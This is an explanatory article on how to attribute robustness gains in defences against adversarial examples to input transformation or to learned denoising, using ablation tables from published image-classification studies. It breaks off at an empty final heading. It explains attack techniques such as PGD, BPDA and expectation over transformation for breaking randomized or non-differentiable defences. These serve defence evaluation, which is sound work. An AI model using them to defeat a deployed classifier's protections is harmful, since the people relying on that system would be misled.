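# Attributing robustness gains to input transformation or denoising in defences against adversarial examples

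## The two stages of a defence and the question of which one helps

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In image classification, the best-studied case, the attacker shifts each pixel value of a photograph by a few levels, and a network that labelled the original correctly misclassifies the altered copy.

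Many defences leave the classifier unchanged and alter the image before the classifier receives it. A common design does this in two stages. The first changes the image crudely, for example by adding random noise, resizing it or compressing it. In the second, a trained network estimates the clean image from the result. When such a defence resists attack, its designers usually credit one of the stages. It is hard to show that they are right, because randomness in either stage disturbs the attacker's calculations and a weak attack makes every design look effective.

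### Budgets, threat models and accuracy

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) count an altered input as adversarial when it lies within a small distance ε of a natural input and the model misclassifies it. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Most image work uses the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all the values at once, each by at most 8 levels up or down, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

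The other common distance, ℓ2, is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images, a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. That is more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 that researchers often set for the same images, so robustness measured under one distance is little evidence of robustness under the other.

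The budget is part of a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues give a scientific reason for writing it down, in addition to the security one, which is that a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify without it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, likewise treats attack success rates as meaningless without a defined threat model.

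The attacker's knowledge causes the most confusion. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights of both the classifier and the defence. A black-box attacker knows none of these internals and has at most some access to the outputs. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), the white-box setting became the most common because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately. Authors use "grey-box" loosely for various positions in between.

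The defence's random numbers matter most when attributing robustness. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. New noise drawn for each classification meets both conditions, so the usual white-box attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the particular draw.

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the pipeline classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack that the threat model allows, since the stated attack can miss a harmful perturbation. A better attack may later lower the number without any change to the defence.

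### The pipeline

The defences in question all fit one expression:

prediction = classifier(denoiser(transformation(x)))

The transformation is a fixed change to the input, such as JPEG compression, or a random one, such as added noise. It has no parameters learned for removing perturbations. The learned denoiser is a trained model that maps a noisy, attacked or degraded image to an estimate of a clean one. Researchers call this purification when the denoiser is a generative model. The classifier is often an ordinary network that others trained on clean images.

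Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, built the plainest instance. Their system adds Gaussian noise to the image, runs a denoiser, classifies the result, repeats this for many noise draws and takes a majority vote. One of their two training objectives asks the denoiser to minimise the average squared difference between its output and the clean image:

loss = E ‖ denoiser(x + noise) − x ‖²

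The other objective trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives the denoised image the same label it gives the clean one. Both objectives use Gaussian noise and no attacks, and the paper states that its denoisers are not meant to remove the adversarial perturbation.

Adding the denoiser nevertheless had a large effect. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, it raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 127/255 from 4% with noise alone to 33%. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a mathematical guarantee rules out every successful perturbation within the budget. Clean accuracy also rose, from 12% to 60%, which suggests that the off-the-shelf classifier handled noisy images poorly and the denoiser corrected this. The guarantee comes from the noise and the vote. The 33% cannot be credited to either stage alone, because noise alone achieved only 4% and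 the denoiser alone would carry no guarantee.

### From image transformations to diffusion purification

Some of the best-known early defences contained no trained denoiser. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five changes to ImageNet photographs. The three simple ones were averaging predictions over 30 random crops, cutting colour depth to 3 bits, and JPEG compression. The other two rebuild the picture. Total variation minimisation drops each pixel with a probability of one half and finds the smoothest image consistent with the rest. Quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a store of a million patches cut from training photographs.

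In their first experiment, the attacker knew the classifier's weights but did not know that a defence existed. Cropping kept 40–60% of predictions correct and the two rebuilding methods kept 30–40% correct, compared with a maximum of 76% on unattacked images. The researchers attributed the strength of the rebuilding methods to their randomness and lack of usable gradients. That advantage vanished when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the same transformations with knowledge of them in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

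Researchers including Gu and Rigazio (2014) and Liao and colleagues (2018) developed learned denoisers around the same time. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, both from 2018, used generative models instead. PixelDefend moved an attacked image towards images that its model rated as likely, and Defense-GAN moved it towards images that its model could produce.

DiffPure, the system that Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced, joined noise and generative model in one procedure. A diffusion model is a network trained to undo the gradual addition of noise. DiffPure first runs the forward process, which mixes the attacked image x with Gaussian noise z:

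xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z

The number ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows, so a larger t means more noise and less picture. An image generator would start from pure noise, whereas DiffPure stops early, at a t that the defender chooses. The reverse process then walks back to t = 0. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, write one step of the common version, DDPM, as

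xₜ₋₁ = ( xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n̂(xₜ, t) ) / √(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ · z′

where n̂ is the network's estimate of the noise in the picture and βₜ sets the size of the step. The bracket subtracts part of the estimated noise. The last term adds a little fresh noise z′.

The choice of t is a compromise, because too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much wipes out the object in the picture. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the best amount of noise differs from image to image, with cleaner images needing less.

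On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had a clean accuracy of 89.02% on the whole test set and a robust accuracy of 70.64% on 512 sampled images. The best comparable network trained on adversarial examples, without extra data, reached a robust accuracy of 65.24%. Later attacks lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy, but subsequent purification work followed its design.

### Where one stage ends

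DiffPure divides most naturally into its forward and reverse processes. Forward noising has no learned parameters and counts as an input transformation, while the reverse process is a learned denoiser. But the reverse process also injects random noise, through the term z′, so someone who credits "the noise" and someone who credits "the reverse process" may be explaining the same gain in accuracy.

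Nie and colleagues measured this in an ablation that kept the trained network and the amount of forward noise but replaced the random reverse process with an equivalent deterministic one. Clean accuracy changed little, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, so about 31 points depend on whether the reverse process is random. From the same data, an author could attribute those points to denoising by counting the whole reverse process as denoising, or to transformation by counting all injected noise as transformation.

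Learned image codecs raise a different difficulty because their parts are trained together. An encoder network compresses the image into a short code, a rounding step discards what the code cannot hold, and a decoder network rebuilds the image. The discarding resembles JPEG and the rebuilding resembles a denoiser, but the decoder does not work without the encoder. Total variation minimisation presents the opposite problem, since it removes information and then reconstructs the image, as a two-stage defence does, but without any training. Quilting also needs no training, but it depends on a million patches from clean images.

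| Pipeline | What discards information | What rebuilds the image | Learned part | Where random draws enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, then a denoiser | Added noise | Denoiser | Denoiser | Noise only |
| Diffusion purification, random reverse steps | Forward noising | Reverse process | Reverse process | Both directions |
| Diffusion purification, deterministic reverse steps | Forward noising | Reverse process | Reverse process | Forward only |
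| Pixel dropout with total variation minimisation | Dropout | Numerical optimisation | None | Dropout |
| Quilting | Patch replacement | Patch replacement | None, but needs clean patches | Choice among similar patches, if several are allowed |
| Learned image codec | Encoder and rounding | Decoder | Encoder and decoder | Usually none |

There is no single correct way to classify these cases. An author has to define the border between transformation and denoising before attributing gains to either, and has to state separately where randomness enters, since either stage can be random. Under the definitions above, total variation minimisation and quilting are transformations, because neither has parameters learned for removing perturbations. A codec belongs with the learned denoisers as a single block, unless the experiment can vary the discarding and rebuilding steps independently.

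### How an attacker computes the perturbation

Every robust accuracy depends on an attack, and the standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat attacking as a search for the allowed perturbation that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible. PGD conducts the search in small steps:

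xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(F(xₖ), y) ) )

F is the whole pipeline, y is the true label, and L is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction to move each pixel value, α is the step size, and Π pulls the result back inside the budget. An evaluator needs PGD, or an iterative attack of similar strength, for any pipeline with usable gradients.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They therefore regard PGD as close to the best an attacker can do with gradients alone. But they tested only plain networks, so the result may not hold for a network behind a noisy or non-differentiable front end.

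Gradient masking is what can go wrong there: the pipeline appears robust because its gradients are uninformative, although harmful perturbations still exist within the budget. Athalye and colleagues found the problem in seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference. For stages that have no useful gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG, they proposed the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a stage g returns something close to its input, the attack runs the real g forwards and pretends on the way back that g did nothing:

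∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

More generally, the backward pass can use any differentiable approximation of the stage, but the forward pass has to use the stage itself. Against two of the defences, attacks that used the approximation in both passes either failed completely or worked far less well.

Random stages need expectation over transformation (EOT). A gradient computed for one noise draw may point the wrong way for the next, so the attacker averages over m draws r₁ to rₘ:

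∇ₓ E[ L(F(x, r), y) ] ≈ (1/m) · Σ ∇ₓ L(F(x, rᵢ), y)

The method came from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) sought perturbations that would still work when viewpoint and lighting changed. They 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle in 82% of photographs. In their two-dimensional tests, altered images kept the attacker's chosen label under an average of 96.4% of random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness change and added noise. Random transformation alone therefore does little to stop an attacker who plans for it. Attacking a pipeline that is both random and non-differentiable, such as quilting, calls for BPDA and EOT together.

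### Three explanations of a gain

If a two-stage defence raises robust accuracy, the reason may be that the transformation destroyed the perturbation. Nie and colleagues argue that forward noise "washes out" the attack, and they prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images decreases as noise accumulates. The theorem is sound, but convergence alone cannot account for correct classification, because the two distributions also converge under noise so heavy that no class is recognisable.

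*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from speech. It tests the stages of AudioPure, a diffusion purifier for audio, separately on a system that verifies speakers' identities. The measure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. Under attack, it was 69.35% without a defence, 3.85% with the full purifier and 4.05% with forward noise alone. Scaling the signal as the forward process does, without adding the noise, left it at 69.35%. The reverse process therefore contributed almost nothing to robustness in this test, and the full purifier took about eleven times as long to run. But the attacker had computed the perturbations on the undefended system, so the experiment shows only that noise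 disrupts perturbations that were not designed to withstand it.

A second possibility is that the denoiser restores the image to a form that the classifier can label correctly, and denoised smoothing is a clear example. Restoration can also fail. *NADD* (2026), a proposal for improving diffusion purification, describes a "purification error" in which the noise has drowned out the perturbation but the reverse process still leads to the wrong class. Gao and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the reverse process undoes some of the robustness gained in the forward process. Liu and colleagues, who report that view, think both it and the wash-out account lack substantial experimental support.

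A defence may also appear robust because the attack was too weak. Masked gradients are a familiar cause, and randomness is a subtler one. Liu and colleagues argue that diffusion purifiers withstand attacks mainly because random draws keep the attacker from finding the most damaging direction, and that the purifiers can be poor at removing perturbations. Whether this robustness is genuine depends on the threat model. The protection is real while the draws stay secret, provided no attacker without them could do better. But if averaging over more draws would have broken the defence, the reported accuracy reflects the limits of the evaluator's computing budget.

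The explanations predict different experimental results. If the transformation causes the gain, removing the denoiser should leave most of the robustness intact, provided that the classifier can handle transformed images. If restoration causes it, removing the denoiser should lower both clean and robust accuracy, as it did on ImageNet. A gain that came from a weak attack should shrink under a stronger one, even with both stages in place.

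## Choosing which variants to compare

Removing the denoiser from a pipeline shows how the transformation performs alone, but not how the denoiser would perform alone. Each stage may also compensate for the loss of the other. An evaluator therefore needs at least four variants: the classifier alone, with only the transformation, with only the denoiser, and with both.

### Gains, interaction and shares

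Let R(none), R(T), R(D) and R(T+D) stand for the robust accuracies of the four variants, where T is the transformation and D the denoiser. The transformation has two gains, depending on whether the denoiser is already there:

gain of T when added first = R(T) − R(none)

gain of T when added last = R(T+D) − R(D)

Swapping T and D gives the denoiser's two gains. "First" and "last" refer to the order in which the evaluator counts the stages. Their order in the pipeline stays the same.

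The interaction is the part of the joint gain that is not the sum of the two first gains:

interaction = R(T+D) − R(T) − R(D) + R(none)

The interaction between input transformation and denoising equals the gain from adding either stage last minus the gain from adding that same stage first. It is positive when each stage adds more with the other present, and negative when their effects overlap.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages a stage's gain over all the orders in which an evaluator could add the stages. Two stages have only two orders, so each stage's share is the mean of its gain when added first and its gain when added last. The table applies these definitions to two invented sets of accuracies, in per cent.

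| Invented example | Neither | T only | D only | Both | Gain of T, first / last | Gain of D, first / last | Interaction | Shapley shares, T / D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages that help each other | 2 | 12 | 25 | 47 | 10 / 22 | 23 / 35 | +12 | 16 / 29 |
| Stages that overlap | 2 | 38 | 40 | 45 | 36 / 5 | 38 / 7 | −31 | 20.5 / 22.5 |

In the first example, an author who wanted to credit the transformation could truthfully report a gain of 22 points, and a critic could just as truthfully report 10. The Shapley shares of 16 and 29 add up to the whole gain of 45, but only because they split the interaction equally between the stages, which is a convention the experiment doesn't test. The shares also hide the interaction, since accuracies of 2, 18, 31 and 47% (also invented) would give the same shares with no interaction at all. Authors who report the shares should therefore always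 include the four accuracies.

With only two stages, first gains, last gains and Shapley shares all rank the stages in the same order. Under each measure, the denoiser's value exceeds the transformation's by R(D) − R(T), which is 13 points in the first example. The amount of credit each stage receives does depend on the measure. Deciding whether a slow denoiser is worth running after an existing transformation requires the denoiser's last gain, while a claim that it works by itself should be based on its first gain.

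Each additional component doubles the number of variants. A diffusion purifier with separate switches for forward noise, the reverse network and random reverse steps has eight combinations, but two are meaningless because they include random reverse steps without the reverse network.

### Why removing one stage at a time misleads

Many ablations start from the complete system and remove one component at a time, which measures only last gains, meaning what each component adds when all the others are already present. In the second invented example, this would make both stages look nearly useless, because removing the transformation lowers the score by 5 points and removing the denoiser lowers it by 7, even though either stage alone raises it by over 35.

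Removing one component at a time can also exaggerate how much each contributes. In *General Adversarial Defense Against Black-box Attacks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained a network with nine loss terms to clean attacked images, and tested it on perturbations computed on a different classifier. The full method had an accuracy of 81.4% on CIFAR-10 under PGD. Three of the terms concern how images of the same class cluster together. Removing these three one at a time lowered accuracy by 10.8, 7.6 and 10.1 points, but removing all three together lowered it by only 3.2. The three terms probably balance one another, so that using two without the third does more harm than using none. The drops in accuracy from removing each of the nine terms in turn add up to 88.8 points, more than the 79.3 points that the whole method gained over no defence.

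In the same paper, Xu and colleagues made a four-way comparison, again of training losses rather than pipeline stages. They tested an older pixel-level loss and their own, each with and without losses computed on the classifier's internal features. Accuracy was 49.5% with the older pixel loss alone and 66.4% with the new one alone. Adding the feature losses raised these to 74.1% and 78.2%, respectively. The new pixel loss therefore added 16.9 points without the feature losses and 4.1 with them, and an author could have reported either figure as its effect.

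### A published table with all four variants

*Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) reported all four cells for a two-stage pipeline. The first stage is a wavelet filter, which splits the image into patterns at several scales and shrinks the weak ones, where noise tends to lie. The paper calls this denoising, but the filter has no learned parameters, so it counts here as a transformation. The second stage is EDSR, a super-resolution network trained to produce sharp enlargements of photographs. It doubles the image's width and height and fills in the detail, and the classifier receives the enlarged image.

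The researchers tested each of three ImageNet classifiers against nine attacks, using 5,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. The table shows four of the 27 combinations. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a very small perturbation that changes the label. DI²FGSM takes many steps and randomly resizes and pads the image as it goes, so that the result works better on other systems. MDI²FGSM adds momentum to those steps.

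| Classifier and attack | Neither | Wavelet filter | Super-resolution | Both | Gain of filter, first / last | Gain of super-resolution, first / last | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v-3, Carlini–Wagner | 0.8 | 76.3 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 75.5 / 0.4 | 94.8 / 19.7 | −75.1 |
| Inception v-3, FGSM at 10/255 | 30.5 | 32.7 | 73.3 | 79.7 | 2.2 / 6.4 | 42.8 / 47.0 | +4.2 |
| Inception v-3, DI²FGSM | 1.4 | 18.3 | 57.2 | 67.9 | 16.9 / 10.7 | 55.8 / 49.6 | −6.2 |
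| ResNet-50, MDI²FGSM | 0.2 | 9.4 | 22.4 | 31.9 | 9.2 / 9.5 | 22.2 / 22.5 | +0.3 |

Mustafa and colleagues concluded that super-resolution provides most of the benefit, and their data support this for the attacks they used. Super-resolution alone beat the filter alone in all 27 combinations. The filter's contribution is much harder to state because, under the Carlini–Wagner attack, it adds either 75.5 points or 0.4, depending on what is already in place.

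The large negative interaction in that row is partly a ceiling effect, since adding the two first gains would give the complete pipeline an accuracy of 171%. Perturbations this small are easy to disrupt, so each stage alone undoes most of them and leaves little for the other to correct. Against MDI²FGSM, where accuracy stays far below 100%, the gains add up almost exactly. The interaction ranges from −79.1 to +4.2 points over all 27 combinations, so it depends on the attack as well as on the two stages. It is also less certain than any single accuracy, because it combines the errors of four measurements.

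These figures are seriously limited because the attacker computed every perturbation on the bare classifier. They show only which stage disrupts perturbations that ignore both stages. Mustafa and colleagues reported results for an attacker who knew the whole defence only on the complete pipeline, using a separate set of 1,000 images. Under iterative FGSM at 16/255, accuracy was 90.1% against the unaware attacker and 30.7% against the informed one, but the four-way table cannot show which stage failed.

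The super-resolution network may itself be a weak point. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found that leading super-resolution networks, including EDSR, were highly vulnerable to attacks aimed at their output. It also found that a crude transformation helped. Shrinking the attacked image by one pixel and restoring its size before passing it to EDSR raised the output's peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of closeness to the correct picture, from 16.14 to 25.01 decibels. A transformation can therefore contribute to robustness by protecting the learned stage that follows it, which would appear as a positive interaction in a four-way table.

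### Control variants

Comparing four variants can show that a stage matters without showing which of its properties is responsible. A denoiser is a trained network, but it also blurs the image, changes its pixel values and sometimes changes its size. Control variants replace a stage with something that shares only some of these properties.

| Control variant | Explanation it tests | What it would mean if robustness stayed the same |
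|---|---|---|
| A classical filter of equal strength in place of the denoiser | The denoiser's training matters | Any smoothing of that strength would do |
| A denoiser trained for another noise level | The denoiser has to match the noise | The benefit does not come from removing that particular noise |
| Noise without denoising, with a classifier that tolerates noise | The image needs restoring | The denoiser only made up for the classifier's intolerance of noise |
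| The two stages in reverse order | One stage prepares the input for the other | The stages probably act independently |

Plain enlargement is a natural control for super-resolution, and Mustafa and colleagues tested it on their set of 1,000 images. Nearest-neighbour interpolation doubles an image's width and height by copying pixels, without any training. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy was 0.3% without a defence, 82.5% with copied pixels and 90.5% with the super-resolution network. Most of the gain that readers of a four-way table would attribute to the trained network therefore comes from enlargement. Across the nine attacks, accuracy was 3 to 19 points higher with the network than with copied pixels. On clean images, however, accuracy was lower with the network (90.4%) than with copied pixels (94.9%).

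Another of their controls doubled an image by copying pixels and then halved it in the same way, which should return the original exactly if the two pixel grids line up. Instead, it raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 0.3% to 44.4%. Perhaps the grids were misaligned, or another step altered the pixel values. Either way, it is worth including a variant that runs images through the same code without intending to change them, because even a rounding error may remove very small perturbations.

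"Equal strength" also needs a definition. In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020) built a learned front end for CIFAR-10 that compares each small image patch with 500 learned patterns. It keeps the 50 strongest responses and randomly drops 95% of those. Of the remaining responses that exceed a threshold, it keeps little more than the signs. A decoder network turns this code back into an image-sized input for the classifier. Because the output looked blurred, the researchers tested whether blurring could explain the robustness. They chose the width of a Gaussian blur to minimise the squared distance between the blurred images and those produced by a reconstructing version of the front end.

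Accuracy under a white-box attack at 8/255 fell to 0% with the blur, while the learned front end kept 39.53% under the strongest attack found. Ordinary blurring of that width therefore does not explain the front end's robustness. But the two were imperfectly matched. Clean accuracy was 91.59% with the blur and 80.06% with the front end, so the blur evidently kept much more of the information that the classifier needs. A second blur, wide enough to lower clean accuracy to 80%, would have been a stricter control. The choice of attack also mattered, because the blur scored 72.80% under a transfer attack designed for the learned front end and appeared to be the better defence.

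The same paper shows that removing a component can lead to the opposite conclusion from replacing it. When Bakiskan and colleagues removed the random dropping, retrained the system and adapted the attacks, accuracy fell from 39.53% to 34.68%. This variant lost its sparsity along with its randomness, because random dropping leaves an average of only 2.5 of the 50 responses, and without it all 50 go on to the threshold. The fall of almost 5 points therefore cannot be attributed to randomness alone. Another variant kept only the strongest response in each patch and dropped nothing at random, so it was sparse but deterministic. Its accuracy was 39.42%, which puts the benefit of randomness at about 0.1 point.

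That figure also depends on how the decoder is trained. In the main design, the researchers trained the decoder together with the classifier. When they trained it separately to reconstruct the image, accuracy was 30.01% with the random code and 19.64% with the sparse deterministic one, a difference of more than 10 points. The effect of randomness on accuracy was therefore about 10 points lower with joint training, a negative interaction. Testing only one of the decoders would have led to a confident but incomplete conclusion about randomness.

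A denoiser trained for the wrong noise level is often an easy control to add, because many projects already have several denoisers. Salman and colleagues trained a separate one for each of four noise levels and always used it at the level it was trained for. Testing each denoiser at every level would give 16 combinations without further training. If accuracy held up for the mismatched pairs, the gains could not depend on removing the added noise precisely. A drop would be harder to interpret, because a mismatched denoiser may leave noise in the image or remove detail, and either would also lower clean accuracy.

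Reversing the stages works best for operations that make sense in either position, such as JPEG compression or wavelet filtering. Noise added after the denoiser goes straight to the classifier and may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the attack. Mustafa and colleagues placed the wavelet filter first because, they argued, super-resolution networks may not handle noise. Running super-resolution first would have tested that reasoning, but they reported only one order.

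### When a stage cannot work alone

The denoiser-only variant is hard to interpret when the transformation is added noise. A denoiser trained to recover x from x + noise has been trained only on noisy images. If the evaluator leaves out the added noise, the denoiser receives a sharp image with a small perturbation, and it may treat fine texture as noise and smooth it away. Low accuracy is then weak evidence of how well the denoiser works in the pipeline it was built for.

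Retraining the denoiser without noise does not solve this. Its usual training loss becomes

loss = E ‖ denoiser(x) − x ‖²

and the best possible solution is to copy the input. The denoiser-only variant would then be the bare classifier under another name. Training on attacked images would give the denoiser something to remove, but it would no longer be the denoiser from the complete pipeline. There is no neutral version of this variant, so an author has to state which one was used and why.

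The transformation-only variant often has a similar weakness, because the classifier has never seen noisy images. Both mismatches lower the single-stage accuracies, R(T) and R(D), and this raises the interaction because both terms are subtracted in calculating it. The interaction of 12 points in the first invented example could therefore mean that the two stages defeat the attack together, or merely that each is badly suited to working alone.

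Clean accuracy helps to tell these apart. The evaluator can repeat the four-way calculation on unattacked images, which have no adversarial perturbation to remove. A large positive interaction there suggests that the components are mismatched.

Varying the amount of noise can also be more informative than switching it on and off. At each level, the evaluator uses a denoiser suited to that level and compares accuracy with and without it. As the noise approaches zero, a well-trained denoiser approaches copying its input, so both accuracy curves start at the bare classifier's accuracy, and no variant gives the denoiser unfamiliar input. Diffusion networks make this easy because they take the noise level as an input. An evaluator can test an inseparable learned codec in a similar way, by comparing several compression rates with no codec.

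### Denoised smoothing: a gain that belongs to the pair

In denoised smoothing the dependence between the stages follows from a formula. Salman and colleagues certify the label that wins the vote within an ℓ2 radius of

radius = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, p₂ is the probability for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the runner-up receives all the remaining copies, the formula simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.25, a radius of 127/255 requires about 97.7% of the noisy copies to receive the winning label.

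The radius is a product of σ, which comes from the noise, and p₁, which the denoiser raises. Without noise, σ and the radius are both zero, however good the denoiser is. With noise but no denoiser, the labels of the noisy copies disagree too often. The two variants without noise therefore score 0% on ImageNet, compared with the earlier results of 4% for noise only and 33% for both stages. Adding the denoiser gains nothing without noise and 29 points with noise, so 29 of the 33 points come from the interaction between the two stages.

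Shapley shares of 18.5 points for the noise and 14.5 for the denoiser would mean little, because both zeros used to calculate them follow from the certification method and do not measure how the classifier behaves under attack. It is better to report certified accuracy with and without the denoiser at the same noise level, and to describe the 29-point difference as what the denoiser adds to a guarantee based on noise.

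Comparing variants at the same noise level takes care, because the summary tables of Salman and colleagues list the best result at each radius, and the noise level that gives the best result can differ from row to row. For a ResNet-34 classifier at a radius of 1.5, for example, they list a certified accuracy of 4% for a denoiser tuned on that classifier and 3% for one tuned on substitute classifiers. The clean accuracies are 16% and 34%, which strongly suggests that the two results come from different noise levels. The 1-point difference is therefore little evidence about how the denoisers compare. The ImageNet comparison at 127/255 does not have this problem, because the paper also plots both curves at σ = 0.25.

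The same tables include a control with noise but no denoising, a classifier trained from the start on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues had done in 2019. At a radius of 0.5, this classifier had a certified accuracy of 52% and a clean accuracy of 70%. The denoiser's gain of 29 points was measured on a classifier that had never seen noise. That is the relevant comparison for someone who cannot retrain the classifier, such as a customer of a commercial image-recognition service, but it would not support a claim that denoising is necessary for robustness. Retraining can also change results when the denoiser is kept. In *Trans-defense* (2025), retraining the classifier on denoised images raised accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 from 71.71% to 84.06%.

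Comparisons of training objectives support the same conclusion. Salman and colleagues found that denoisers trained to preserve the classifier's label generally certified more images than those trained only to minimise squared error, even though their outputs had visible artefacts and looked less like the originals. The denoiser seems to help mainly by giving the classifier inputs that it labels consistently, which it can do without faithfully restoring the photograph.

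## Keeping training, strength and cost equal across variants

Two variants often differ in more than the stage being tested. If one classifier had extra training, or one pipeline runs at a stronger setting or uses more computation, the effects of those differences are also attributed to the stage. Training is the hardest of these to keep equal because it can add robustness in one experiment and remove it in another.

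### A gain that may come from retraining

The 12-point gain that *Trans-defense* reports from retraining its classifier has several possible causes. The researchers trained a denoiser on attacked images, froze it, and retrained the classifier on attacked images that the denoiser had processed. The classifier may have improved because it learned what denoised images look like. It may also have learned to resist whatever perturbation the denoiser left behind, in which case the gain would come from adversarial training (training a network on attacked examples). Or the attack may have become less effective because the retrained weights no longer matched those of the model it was designed for.

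Choosing between these requires knowing which model the researchers attacked, and the text never states it. It describes no attack through the denoiser. It reports the accuracy of the bare classifiers under attack and then that of the defended ones, which suggests that the perturbations came from the bare classifier. The results fit this reading. Without retraining, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.71% under FGSM and 74.81% under PGD. PGD should do more damage to the model it attacks, but one-step perturbations such as FGSM's often transfer better to other models.

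Each explanation has its own control. Retraining on denoised clean images would show the effect of familiarity, and retraining on attacked images without any denoiser would show the effect of adversarial training. Computing new attacks on the retrained pipeline would remove any advantage from outdated perturbations. *Trans-defense* comes closest to such a control by listing adversarial training as a rival method, with 61.71% accuracy under FGSM.

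Under all four attacks on CIFAR-10, the accuracy listed for the denoiser without retraining is exactly 10.00 points higher than that listed for adversarial training. Separate measurements would almost never produce this pattern, and the paper does not explain it. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 12-point gain is weak evidence about either retraining or denoising.

### Denoising inside an adversarially trained network

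An older experiment separated training from denoising more carefully. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019) put the denoising inside the classifier because they had noticed that small pixel perturbations produce strong, scattered activity in a network's internal feature maps. For each position, their denoising block takes a weighted average of the features at all positions, giving similar features more weight. A small learned layer then mixes the feature channels, and the block adds the result back to its input.

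They inserted four such blocks into ResNet-152, a standard 152-layer classifier, and trained the whole network on images attacked with PGD. The comparison network went through the same adversarial training but had no such blocks. The attacker knew the whole network, could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 256, and tried to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class.

| ResNet-152 with adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Under 10 PGD steps | Under 100 steps | Under 2,000 steps |
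|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without denoising blocks | 62.32 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| With four denoising blocks | 65.30 | 55.7 | 45.5 | 42.6 |

Feature denoising blocks added 3.2 points of the 28-point gain over the previous best result against the 10-step attack, which was 27.9%. Using 152 layers instead of 101 added 2.8 points, and the remaining 21.8 came from differences in training and network design between Xie and colleagues' work and the earlier work. A reader who saw only the two headline figures might credit the whole gain to denoising. Networks with ordinary training usually have almost no accuracy under a white-box attack of this kind, so adversarial training probably accounts for nearly all of the 52.5% that the 152-layer network reached without the blocks.

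Xie and colleagues also tested whether the blocks helped only by making the network larger. A "null" block kept the learned mixing layer but left out the averaging, so it had as many parameters as the simpler denoising blocks. Under white-box attack, networks with any type of denoising block they tried, even one that took a plain local average, were more accurate than networks with the null block or with four extra ordinary blocks. Averaging without the mixing layer reduced accuracy to 52.1% under 10 attack steps and 36.8% under 100, below the network with no added blocks.

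Clean accuracy also rose by 3 points, so part of the gain in robust accuracy comes from a classifier that is better in general. Robust accuracy as a fraction of clean accuracy rose only from 84.2% to 85.3% under a 10-step attack, and from 62.9% to 65.2% under a 2,000-step attack. For the blocks without adversarial training, the paper reports only clean accuracy, which the blocks barely changed. Without robust accuracy for this variant, readers cannot calculate the interaction between denoising and adversarial training, or tell whether the blocks resist attack by themselves.

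### When retraining removes the protection

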